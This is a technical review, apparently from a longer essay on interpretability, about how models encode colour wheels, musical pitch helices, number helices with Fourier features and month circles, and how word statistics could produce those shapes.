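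Rotating a and b together leaves every distance unchanged, as it does with the cosine and sine of the weekday circle. So a study that compares only distances can show that a model's colours have the shape of CIELAB, but not that the model has a red–green axis and a yellow–blue axis.

Comparing distances can still rule out some alternatives. Modell and colleagues concluded that the colours in OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3 form a cycle of hues, rather than being ordered by wavelength or by the red, green and blue (RGB) intensities of a screen. A colour wheel joins red and violet through purple, although they are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. No single physical quantity that rises steadily across the spectrum would produce that.

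### Early evidence from words and answers

The first studies tested whether a model trained only on text could learn how colours relate to each other. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared vectors for 18 one-word colour terms with the CIELAB positions of 330 colour chips. They checked whether terms with similar vectors name similar colours, and whether a linear map can turn the vectors into positions in colour space. Both tests found a significant match, which was better for warm colours than for cool ones and depended partly on how often a term occurs in fixed phrases and on its grammatical role. Simple counts of which words occur together did almost as well as the language models, so learning a rough order of colours doesn't require much computation.

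In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-3 could match names to colours it had not seen in the prompt. They used 367 colour names with their RGB codes. Each prompt gave the names of six main colours and of 57 others from one region, such as the reds, and then asked for the name of a colour from elsewhere, such as navy blue. GPT-3 could have memorised the codes from web pages, so they repeated the test after rotating the whole colour space. The code for "red" then belonged to some other colour, but the relations between colours stayed the same. As a further control, they assigned the names to codes at random.

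GPT-3's first answer was correct in 23 per cent of cases with the true codes, 21 per cent with rotated codes and 11 per cent with random ones. Four smaller GPT-2 models never exceeded 11 per cent. The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". A model could have produced much the same pattern by always naming the nearest of the six main colours in the prompt, because those examples rotate together with the test colours. But Patel and Pavlick found the same trend, with lower scores, when they accepted only exact names, and this strategy can't explain that result. GPT-3 seems to have used the relations between colours. Rotation made so little difference that GPT-3 can't have depended much on memorised values along the original three axes.

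Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours from 0 to 1. The prompts gave 14 colours as hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for RGB values, and included three human ratings as examples. GPT-4's average ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together on a map, and recovered the familiar colour wheel. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but its advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch.

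A model's ratings can form a colour wheel even if its activations do not. A hex code already contains three colour coordinates, and the fully saturated colours form a loop around six edges of the RGB cube. A model that only compared the digits of two codes would give ratings that scaling could turn into a ring. GPT-4's training data may also have included colour theory, and when Marjieh and colleagues asked it to explain its ratings, it mentioned hue and brightness. Scaling can also mislead because it produces a map even from ratings that break the rules that distances must obey. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recalls the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgements break these rules.

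### A weak match in the activations

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) studied five text-only models and PaliGemma2, which also accepts images. They used 8,521 plain colour descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and 21,364 more fanciful ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". Each description was paired with its colour's position in CIELAB. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each description. They then measured the similarity between every pair of descriptions in the model and every pair of colours in CIELAB, and scored how well the two sets of similarities agreed. The score is 1 for identical sets and close to zero for shuffled data.

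The scores were mostly between 0.0 and 0.2. They peaked in the early to middle layers and had fallen by about 80 per cent at the last layer. In a check with equal samples of 122 descriptions, the text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and showed the same decline. For three of the five, including Llama-3.1-8B, the peak was at layer 0, which contains the token vectors before the model has processed them. At this layer, the average for "dark green" is the average of the vectors for "dark" and "green". In these three models, the token vectors therefore matched human colour space best, and further computation made the match worse.

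Colour descriptions in different languages matched each other more closely than those in any language matched CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues compared descriptions of the same colours in two languages at a time and found agreement scores from about 0.15 to 0.7. Averaged over pairs of languages, the scores were 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. They conclude that the models learn a shared geometry of how people talk about colour, which differs from the geometry of how people see it. Related languages also share pieces of words, which may account for some of the agreement.

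A low score doesn't rule out a colour wheel. The measure uses every dimension of the activation, and the descriptions also differ in wording, length and grammar. If these other differences were large, a perfect wheel in two or three of several thousand dimensions would barely affect the similarities. This may explain part of the decline in later layers. The score tended to fall when a few directions dominated the variance, and such directions could mask colour without removing it. But linear classifiers for colour also became less accurate in later layers, so some of the information probably became harder to read.

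### The wheel in Llama and the ring in image models

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports a much clearer shape in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took the layer 19 activation at the last token of about 900 prompts, which all read "The hex code … is for the color" and differed only in the hex code. PCA showed a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as another dimension. Keeping the wording fixed removes most of the variation between descriptions that could hide a wheel. The two results are compatible because colour can form an orderly surface and still make up a small part of what an activation contains.

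The researchers also steered the model around the ring. They divided the hues into bins, found the average activation for each, and moved the activation for one prompt in small steps from each average to the next. The probabilities of "red", "orange", "yellow" and four other names changed smoothly and in the expected order, which is good evidence that the region affects the answer. But every step could change all the retained principal components at once, so the experiment tested the whole ring and not its possible parts.

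The prompt makes the result harder to interpret. The next word after "is for the color" is a colour name, and the model may already be computing that prediction by layer 19 of 32. An apparent position between green and blue could therefore be a mixture of predictions for "green" and "blue". Smoothly changing probabilities would fit either interpretation.

In models that accept images, pictures produce the clearest ring. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* describes vectors for 100 hues spaced evenly around the wheel of HSV, a colour scale common in image-editing software. The vectors formed a closed ring in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, but the greens were bunched together. The researchers attribute the bunching to the shared name "green", which makes these hues more alike than their positions on the HSV wheel would suggest.

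The bunching could also come from HSV, which stretches the greens compared with CIELAB. For fully saturated colours, the 60 degrees of HSV hue from a yellowish green to a bluish green cover only about 20 degrees in CIELAB, while the 60 degrees from red to yellow cover 63. A model that represented hues exactly as people see them would therefore also show bunched greens when measured against HSV. Showing that names cause the bunching would require spacing the hues evenly in CIELAB and checking whether the vectors are still close together within "green" and far apart at its borders. The researchers leave open whether the language part of the model causes the pattern.

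This study also links the models' activations to their answers. The models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most like a target colour. Their confidence correlated more strongly with similarity between the hue vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with distance on the HSV wheel (0.60 to 0.66), but the two measures predicted which square a model chose about equally well. The warped ring is therefore not just an artefact of plotting, whatever the cause of its shape.

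### Opponent axes or basic categories?

If the wheel consists of opponent axes plus lightness, three directions should be enough to recover a colour's position, including for new colours and new wordings. Each direction should also have its own effect on the model. The paraboloid fits the first prediction fairly well, since hue and lightness make up most of the visible structure. The weak match with CIELAB counts against these axes organising the activation as a whole, but they could still exist within a small part of it.

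A study of an image autoencoder shows what stronger evidence would look like. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (Arias, Solà and colleagues, 2025) examined the part of an image generator that compresses a picture into four channels of numbers. The researchers fed it 300 plain images that varied in hue, saturation and intensity. Three principal components accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance. One followed intensity, another ran from green to magenta, and the third ran from blue to orange. Hue was the angle in the plane formed by the last two.

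The four channels make these axes less arbitrary than axes in a language model. When the researchers kept only one channel and set the rest to zero, the decoder turned the third channel mainly into contrasts between green and magenta, and the fourth mainly into contrasts between blue and orange. But the fourth channel carries shape as well as colour, since it alone recovered 56 per cent of the recoverable structure in grey images of shapes. The network also learned from pictures, whose pixels contain colour directly, so it is weak evidence about a model that learned from text.

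The best evidence for a colour axis in text-only models is that linear classifiers can separate warm colours from cool ones. The most accurate classifier that Loyola and colleagues trained reached 96.7 per cent, in Mistral 7B. An opponent axis would make this possible, but so would a direction that adds up separate features for "red", "orange" and "yellow". The task also left out hues between 270 and 330 degrees, which include pure blue. An accurate classifier also doesn't show that the model uses the direction the classifier found. In the image models, steering with directions from trained classifiers changed the reported colour in only 3.7 per cent of trials for Qwen and Gemma. Steering with differences between average activations changed it in 85 and 96 per cent of trials.

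Basic colour categories are the main alternative to opponent axes. English has eleven basic colour terms, such as "red", "brown" and "grey", and a model could have one direction for each. If so, colours with the same basic name should be close together, gaps should appear at the borders between names, and languages with different sets of basic terms should have different geometries. The results of Loyola and colleagues seem to support this, though shared words could also explain them. English descriptions with a basic term, such as "bright red", reached peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41 against CIELAB, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10. However, "bright red" and "dark red" share a word as well as a category, and shared words make averaged activations similar and tend to go with similar colours. A fairer test would compare names that share a category but no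 word, such as "crimson" and "scarlet".

Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), which allows a test across languages. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 colour chips and a list of 15 colour names in English or Russian. In Russian, GPT-4 most often chose *siniy* for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. GPT-4 therefore applied roughly the right Russian categories to the same codes. It could do this by choosing different words at the end, without any change to an underlying wheel, so we can't infer the model's geometry from these answers.

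Eleven perpendicular colour directions would not form a ring, just as seven perpendicular weekday vectors would not. A ring requires the categories to overlap, or in-between colours to belong to two of them. Suppose a model has four perpendicular directions, for red, yellow, green and blue, and represents each in-between hue as half of one neighbour and half of the other. Orange is then half red and half yellow, and purple is half blue and half red. PCA on these eight vectors places them around a square in colour-wheel order. The first two components account for 75 per cent of the variance, and one can choose them to be "red minus green" and "yellow minus blue".

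A researcher who plotted this imaginary model would see two opponent axes, although the model contains only four categories. So a picture of a colour wheel can't show which of the two accounts is correct. The accounts differ in what happens when a feature is removed. If red and green are opposite values on one opponent axis, removing that feature affects both, whereas removing a separate "red" category changes red, orange and purple but not green.

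### Modifiers and objects

Modifiers can explain at most part of colour space. If "dark" has its own direction, then dark red could be a sum of "dark" and "red", but that would not explain what "red" consists of or why orange lies next to it. On this account, the step from "red" to "dark red" should also turn "blue" into "dark blue". As the CIELAB figures showed, a model that copied human colour space exactly would break this rule, because darkening also pulls each colour towards grey. A paraboloid would break it too, because its width changes with its height.

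The studies of text-only models did not measure this step directly. At layer 0, the averages that Loyola and colleagues used are sums of word vectors by construction, so additivity there is not evidence of how the model combines the words. Their classifiers could distinguish light colours from dark and bright from muted, most accurately between layers 2 and 10. This is evidence that lightness and saturation can be read separately, but not that each modifier adds a fixed step.

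Objects could supply the attributes that colours share. "Red" might be partly "the colour of blood" and "the colour of ripe tomatoes", and neighbouring colours might overlap because people use them to describe similar things. If so, the names of objects should activate the same directions as the names of their colours, and descriptions that only mention objects should match colour space fairly well. The evidence counts against the second prediction, since fanciful names, which often refer to objects, kept less of the structure of CIELAB than plain ones. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also found that the match holds for one-word colour terms but drops for subjective or abstract descriptions. But many fanciful names are obscure, and a model that can't work out the colour of "the swan" from the name may still use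 swans in its representation of white.

Object associations are better supported as an explanation of how the order arises. The influence of fixed phrases that Abdou and colleagues found, and the success of simple word counts, both suggest that the words that appear near colour words affect their vectors. Loyola and colleagues also suggest that phrases such as "sky blue" and "blood red" produce the match with CIELAB in early layers, but they did not test this. Even if they are right, we still would not know what the model's "blue" is made of.

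### A causal test of hue

No study appears to have tested any of these decompositions of hue by intervening in a text-only model. Loyola and colleagues leave interventions to future work. The steering in Llama-3.1-8B moved whole colours along the ring, and the colour swaps in image models replaced one whole colour vector with another.

A suitable experiment could use the same Llama model with sentences that require a colour without asking for its name, such as "The scarf was crimson, the same colour as a ripe". It would compare the answers "tomato", "banana", "lime" and "plum". This would reduce the risk of mistaking the model's preparation to name a colour for a position on the wheel. The researchers would estimate the red–green and yellow–blue directions, and a direction for each basic colour category, from some colours and wordings and test them on others.

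They would then remove the red direction from sentences about green things. If red and green are ends of one axis, green should lose its greenness, and because green's b value is 83, the model's answer should shift from "lime" towards "banana". The answer should stay at "lime" if red and green are separate categories. A "red" direction estimated by subtracting the average colour would slightly affect every other colour, so the test is whether green changes much more than yellow and blue do. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much damage any such change causes.

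This test could show that red and green are opposites without showing that the model uses these axes rather than others. To test that, the researchers would remove directions in the hue plane one at a time, every few degrees, and record which later parts of the network respond. If the model uses opponent axes, most parts should respond to one of two perpendicular directions. If it treats the ring as a unit, the directions that parts respond to should be spread evenly around it. If it uses basic colour categories, those directions should cluster at each colour name, and the clusters should differ between English and Russian prompts.

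The same set-up would test the other two candidates. If modifiers are fixed steps, adding the difference between the model's representations of "dark red" and "red" to its representation of a sentence about something blue should make the model treat that thing as dark blue. To test objects, the researchers would estimate a red direction from sentences about blood, tomatoes and fire engines that contain no colour words. If removing this direction impairs the model's ability to process "crimson" but not "turquoise", the colour and the objects share a feature. If the model still processes "crimson" normally, the objects may have shaped the wheel during training without being part of it.

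## Can a pitch helix be split into a line and circles?

A musical scale that starts on C reaches another C after twelve semitones (the steps between neighbouring piano keys), but the new C is higher, so the scale does not form a closed circle as hues do. Music psychologists therefore distinguish pitch height, which keeps rising, from pitch class, which repeats every octave. In 1982 Roger Shepard combined the two in a helix, a curve that climbs steadily and makes one turn per octave.

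If n is the number of semitones above some C, a simple version of the helix puts the note at

(cos(2πn/12), sin(2πn/12), n/12)

The first two coordinates give the pitch class and the third gives the height in octaves.

| Note | n | Position on the helix | Angle | Angle with 7n in place of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 0° | 0° |
| C♯ | 1 | (0.87, 0.50, 0.08) | 30° | 210° |
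| D | 2 | (0.50, 0.87, 0.17) | 60° | 60° |
| F | 5 | (−0.87, 0.50, 0.42) | 150° | 330° |
| G | 7 | (−0.87, −0.50, 0.58) | 210° | 30° |
| Next C | 12 | (1.00, 0.00, 1.00) | 0° | 0° |

The next C is 1.00 away from the first one, about as close as D (1.01) and much closer than G (2.02). Stretching the vertical axis would change these distances, and the formula doesn't specify how far to stretch it.

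The last column comes from multiplying n by 7 inside the angle. Seven semitones make a fifth, the interval from C to G. G is now next to C, and C♯ is almost opposite it. This is the circle of fifths, which musicians use because neighbouring keys on it share most of their notes. Each pitch class still has its own angle, because 7 and 12 have no common factor. The same twelve pitch classes can form two different circles, and a vector can contain both in separate planes.

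The helix is a line plus a circle by construction, since every position is the sum of a height and a point on the circle. But it is not separable under the definition of Engels and colleagues. A note's exact height determines its pitch class, so over three full octaves the two share 3.58 bits of information, and no rotation of the axes makes them independent. Whether a model treats height and pitch class as separate variables depends on its computations, and the question arises only if the model has a pitch helix.

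### Pitch in language models

Language models learn about musical notes from text rather than sound. Marjieh and colleagues, who collected the colour ratings described earlier, also gave GPT models the frequencies of two notes in hertz and asked how similar the notes were. The 25 notes covered two octaves. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of human listeners, about as high as the agreement between two halves of the human data (0.90). Rated similarity fell as the interval between notes grew, but rose sharply at exactly 12 semitones (one octave). Multidimensional scaling of GPT-3's ratings produced a helix with one turn per octave.

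The rise in ratings at the octave is better evidence than the neat helix. Before scaling, the researchers averaged the ratings of all pairs with the same interval, so C–G and D–A received the same value. This averaging makes every note's surroundings look alike, which favours an evenly wound curve. However, a model could identify octaves by arithmetic, since an octave doubles the frequency in hertz, for example from 261.6 to 523.3. GPT-4's explanations mentioned both octaves and frequency ratios.

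Activations have so far shown less evidence of a helix. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave four open models prompts such as "The description of sound of musical tone 261.63 Hz" and mapped the last token's activation at every layer. The notes were poorly ordered in early layers, formed a smooth arc in the middle layers and lost this shape in later layers. Pitch height alone would produce an arc, and the study does not describe the curve looping back at each octave, even in three-dimensional maps.

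The arc may not represent pitch, because the prompts differ only in a number, and the same numbers followed by "grams" might trace a similar curve. So far, the pitch helix has been found only in language models' answers. A direct test for the circle in their activations would check whether notes 12 semitones apart have more similar activations than notes 11 or 13 apart.

### Pitch in models trained on music

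Models trained on recordings are a different case, because pitch has a helical structure in sound itself. A typical note with frequency f also contains the frequencies 2f, 3f, 4f and so on, called harmonics. The note an octave higher contains 2f, 4f and 6f, which are all in the lower note too.

Lostanlen, Sridhar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Helix Topology of Musical Pitch*, recovered a helix from this overlap without training a neural network. They measured the loudness of 72 narrow frequency bands in 1,212 recordings of single notes. They linked each band to the three whose loudness was most correlated with its own, and mapped the bands by their distance along the links. The bands formed a helix with one turn per octave. When they used only harp notes, which have little energy at 2f, the bands formed an almost straight line. City noise showed no octave pattern.

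In *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) looked for the helix in two music generators, Jukebox and MusicGen. They played each model 36 notes over three octaves on 92 synthesised instruments and averaged the activations over time. For each layer, they took the first five principal components and fitted a helix with nine adjustable parameters to each of the ten possible sets of three. The score, called helicality, is one divided by the mean squared distance between the points and the fitted curve. For each instrument, they kept the best score from any layer.

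The average score was 2.28 for Jukebox and 1.16 for MusicGen, compared with 0.37 for random points. In Jukebox, scores were highest in the deeper layers and ranged from 0.81 for the ocarina to 9.41 for the Hammond organ. However, notes arranged by pitch height along a gently bent line might also score higher than random points, because a helix with a small radius is nearly a line. The evidence for a helix is more convincing for the high-scoring instruments than for all instruments. For a clean electric guitar, the best-fitting curve made two turns per octave, which gives C and F♯ the same angle, so that circle does not encode pitch class.

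Experiments with artificial tones suggest that the helix reduces to attributes. Notes an octave apart would be close because they share frequencies, just as overlapping attributes put the weekdays in order in the earlier example. Harmonics at 2, 4 and 8 times the main frequency raised the score, while those at 3, 5, 6 and 7 times mostly lowered it. The best tone contained half the main frequency, the main frequency, and 2, 4 and 8 times it, so it shares four of its five frequencies with the same tone an octave higher. A pure tone, which has no harmonics, shares none and scored only 0.62 in Jukebox. Yagi and colleagues leave open whether the main network forms the helix or inherits it from the stage that converts sound into tokens.

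*From Isolated feature to Orbits* (Lin and Xia, 2026) reports a different kind of circle in two other music models, MuQ and MusicFM. Lin and Xia trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on versions of the same music, each version a semitone higher than the last. The training encouraged an element that responds to C major in one version to have a counterpart with the same number that responds to C♯ major in the next. They then found the element in the original SAE whose direction best matched this counterpart's, and called it the successor. In both models, following successors produced a closed ring of twelve elements for major chords and another for minor chords.

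Each of these rings, which Lin and Xia call orbits, consists of twelve separate directions. Repeated transposition leads back to the first direction, but the directions need not form a round shape. Lin and Xia also acknowledge that the rings may have length twelve because each step is a semitone. Listing the same elements in steps of seven semitones would give the circle of fifths, so the ring doesn't show which chords are close together in the model. *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings* (2026) measured the distances between chords in models that learned from which chords occur together, and found the chords roughly in circle-of-fifths order.

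MuQ had a third ring, whose elements respond when the current chord is the subdominant, the chord on the fourth note of the key. Linear classifiers could also detect the tonic, or home chord, though less accurately, but the SAE had no elements for it. Lin and Xia suggest that the classifier detects the tonic by combining other chord features, and they could indeed infer the key from a weighted sum of chord elements. An SAE can miss variables that a model uses, so the absence of tonic elements doesn't prove that MuQ has no separate tonic feature. Still, a classifier that reads height or a cosine from a helix could likewise be combining other features.

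### The number helix

The best-studied helix in language models represents whole numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) provided a basis for this finding in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, which studied a version of GPT-2-XL that they had trained further on addition. They found Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of a number that repeat with a fixed period. Long-period features gave the answer's approximate size, and short-period features determined its last digit and whether it was even or odd.

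Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined such features with a line. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and modelled the activation at the number a as

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each column of the matrix C is a direction in activation space. The bracket holds nine values, which are the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of four periods. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in GPT-J's activations. The researchers added a period of 100 partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

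They judged the fit mainly by its effect on the model's answers, not by the share of variance it explains. In a prompt such as "12 + 35", they replaced the activation at "12" with the fitted vector for 27 and measured how much the score for the answer 62 rose. For GPT-J, the rise was 7.21 on average at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation for 27. Nine principal components gave 6.13 and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but a helix fitted after shuffling the numbers did not work. Removing the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

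GPT-J represents more about numbers than the helix captures. Principal components did better than the helix when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve "x − a = 0".

To add two numbers, a model could turn each circle by the sum of the two angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. For 27 + 35, the angles are:

| Period | 27 | 35 | Sum of the angles | What the result gives |
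|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | an even number |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | last digit 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | 62 |

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, which copy information between tokens, bring the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs, which process each token's activation separately, build the sum's helix in layers 14 to 18 and turn it into an answer in layers 19 to 27. There is good evidence for where the sum's helix appears, but the researchers could not isolate how the MLPs compute it. The helix also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J. Llama-3.1-8B is the model in which *Arithmetic in the Wild* later found one addition mechanism for numbers and calendar terms.

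### Separating the line from the circles

For numbers below 100, the line adds little. The circles alone raised the score for the right answer by 6.83, which is 95 per cent of what the full helix achieved. The circle with period 100 goes around only once between 0 and 99, so it also encodes size. Its sine has a correlation of −0.78 with the number, and the directions fitted to the sine and the number overlap, so separating the line from this large circle is partly a choice of description.

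In principle a line would be enough, because a number's position on it determines all the angles, but in practice the line is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers that explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in position, yet adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect the calculation against small errors. Neighbouring numbers are far apart on a short-period circle, which makes them easier to distinguish, while a long-period circle identifies the rough region.

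The circles with short periods seem to be separate from the representation of size. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28 per cent. An error of 10 leaves the angles for periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, so the model had the last digit right and the size wrong. Zhou and colleagues found a similar division in GPT-2-XL, where they could remove the long-period components from the attention outputs, or the short-period ones from the MLP outputs, without harming performance. This evidence supports splitting the helix more strongly than the formula does, because the formula can be split whether or not the model uses the separate parts.

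### Is each circle the smallest unit?

Splitting a circle further, into a cosine and a sine, achieves much less. The cosine of a sum depends on both coordinates of both numbers:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

As on the weekday circle, neither coordinate is enough by itself, and the choice of axes is arbitrary. Adding 1 rotates the circle with period 10 by 36 degrees. This changes the line along which each direction in the plane lies but keeps the plane itself in place, so the plane is the smallest part that one can follow on its own during addition. The neurons are consistent with this, since Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each neuron's input with waves that could peak at any number, without a shared cosine and sine.

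Period 2 is an exception. Its sine is zero for every whole number, and its cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the circle reduces to two points on a line, and adding 1 swaps them. This part of the helix is therefore a simple one-dimensional feature that represents whether a number is even or odd.

The circle with period 10 is a harder case, because a last digit consists of two independent facts: whether the number is even, and its remainder after division by 5. If all ten digits are equally common, neither fact tells us anything about the other. But the circle is not a sum of the two. Its cosine is a product:

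cos(2πa/10) = (−1)ᵃ × cos(4πa/5)

The first factor depends only on whether a is even, and the second only on the remainder. A model with separate features for these two facts would have to multiply the features to get the circle, so the circle can save later layers that multiplication even if it adds no information.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Convergent Evolution* on which of these parts a model contains. They trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on ordinary text and used linear classifiers to read remainders from its number vectors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifiers scored 96 for even or odd, 64 for the remainder after division by 5, and 85 for the last digit. The last two scores correspond to raw accuracies of about 71 and 87 per cent. If the vectors held only separate parts for even–odd and for the remainder after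 division by 5, the last digit should be harder to read than that remainder, since it requires both. The vectors therefore probably also contain something specific to the last digit, such as the circle with period 10.

The same study shows that a visible period does not guarantee a usable circle. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a stronger period-10 signal than the transformer after training on the same text, but linear classifiers could not read the last digit from it at all. The size and direction of the differences between numbers with the same last digit hid the signal. Even counts of how often each number occurs in the text have Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A Fourier plot is therefore weaker evidence than a successful linear reading.

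Experiments on arithmetic suggest that the number base influences which features a model learns. When Fu and colleagues trained models to add in base 15, linear classifiers could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 the classifiers' accuracy stayed at chance. The researchers link this to 16 not being a product of smaller numbers without a common factor, as 10 and 15 are. Twelve is such a product (3 × 4), so a model could in principle replace the circle of pitch classes with a cycle of three and a cycle of four. The studies of music models did not test for this. Seven is prime, so a cycle of seven equally common weekdays cannot be split into independent parts this way.

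## Do the shapes come from word statistics or from the analysis?

Jake Mendel's 2024 essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* bases the objection about weekday order on a test of whether a list of features explains a set of activations. One person describes the features in ordinary words and says when each is active, and another tries to build a working substitute for the activations from that description alone. The substitute would have the days in no particular order instead of the calendar order found in the model. Giving the second person the feature directions would fix the order, but Mendel regards this as copying the model rather than explaining it.

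Another way to describe the directions for the months is to list the similarity between every pair. These numbers fix the whole arrangement apart from rotations and reflections, so they would reproduce the circle. Mendel was unsure whether a large table of correlations counts as something one understands. Twelve months make 66 pairs, and 66 unexplained numbers explain little. But if the similarity of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, the table has just six different values, one for each distance from one month to six. Research published in 2026 found that text has roughly this regularity, and that the regularity is enough to produce a circle.

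### How a table of correlations becomes a circle

Suppose each month has a correlation of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours, 0.2 with the months two away and 0 with all others. January's row of the table is then 1, 0.5 and 0.2, followed by seven zeros, 0.2 and 0.5. February's row is the same list shifted one place, and so on through December. A table with this property is called circulant.

PCA on such a table looks for patterns of twelve numbers, one per month, that keep their form when one multiplies them by the table. The factor by which a pattern grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue, which also measures how much variance the pattern accounts for. One candidate is a wave with one cycle a year, in which month j has the value cos(30°j). Multiplying by the table gives month j the new value

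cos(30°j) + 0.5 [cos(30°(j−1)) + cos(30°(j+1))] + 0.2 [cos(30°(j−2)) + cos(30°(j+2))]

Since cos(x − y) + cos(x + y) = 2 cos x cos y, this equals

(1 + cos 30° + 0.4 cos 60°) × cos(30°j) ≈ 2.07 × cos(30°j)

The wave keeps its form and grows by a factor of 2.07. The matching sine wave is the same wave shifted three months later, and the table treats all starting months alike, so the sine wave grows by the same factor. The cosine and the sine therefore come as a pair, and plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle. Faster waves work the same way.

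| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Components | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same value for every month) | 2.40 | 1 | removed |
| 1 | 2.07 | 2 | 43% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 1 | 4% |

PCA first subtracts the average of all the months, which removes the constant pattern in the first row. The yearly pair is then the largest, but it accounts for less than half of the variance. The next pair completes two cycles a year, so January and July, which are opposite each other on the first circle, coincide on the second.

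The calendar order arises because correlation falls with distance. With a different rule, the same calculation gives a different order. For the twelve pitch classes, suppose the correlation is 0.5 between notes a fifth apart and 0.2 between notes two fifths apart. The eigenvalues are the same as before, but the leading pair of eigenvectors now arranges the notes in the circle of fifths. This could explain why models that learned chords from their co-occurrence put them in roughly that order.

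### From the statistics of text to the shape of vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned this idea into a theory of word vectors. They began with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words occur near each other. Their measure of association between words i and j is

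M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is how often the two words occur near each other, and P_i P_j is how often they would do so by chance. The measure is zero for unrelated words and 0.67 for a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance would suggest. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that the principal components of word2vec-style vectors are approximately the leading eigenvectors of this table.

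The new assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them. The months' part of the table is then circulant, and a month at angle θ in the year has a vector proportional to

(√λ₁ cos θ, √λ₁ sin θ, √λ₂ cos 2θ, √λ₂ sin 2θ, …)

with λ₁ and λ₂ the eigenvalues for one and two cycles a year. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows, and so does the association between years. The relative sizes of all the waves then depend on a single number, the rate of that fall. Whatever the rate, the formula for closely spaced dates gives the twice-yearly wave more than half the height of the yearly one. The theory thus predicts a loop that bends up and down like a crisp, not a flat circle. This matches the undulating loops that Modell and colleagues had plotted from Mistral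 7B.

Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The first component rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle (or the reverse), and later components go up and down more often. Plotting any two against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure made by combining two waves of different frequency.

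To test these predictions, Karkada and colleagues computed vectors for 25,000 words from 3.37 million Wikipedia articles. Months formed the expected loop, and years formed the expected open curve, with small kinks at the two world wars. The kinks appear because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years aren't interchangeable with others, which breaks the symmetry slightly. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as one word, all 365 dates formed a loop with the predicted waves. For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that the association between two states depends on their distance on the map, and the leading components varied slowly from region to region as predicted.

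The researchers found similar shapes for months, years and states in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. This result supports the theory less strongly than the word-vector results do, because the proofs cover only word embeddings and the statistics came from Wikipedia, not from Gemma's training data. The researchers also judged the match mostly by comparing plots. As a reason to expect the theory to carry over to language models, they cite earlier studies that found these models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones.

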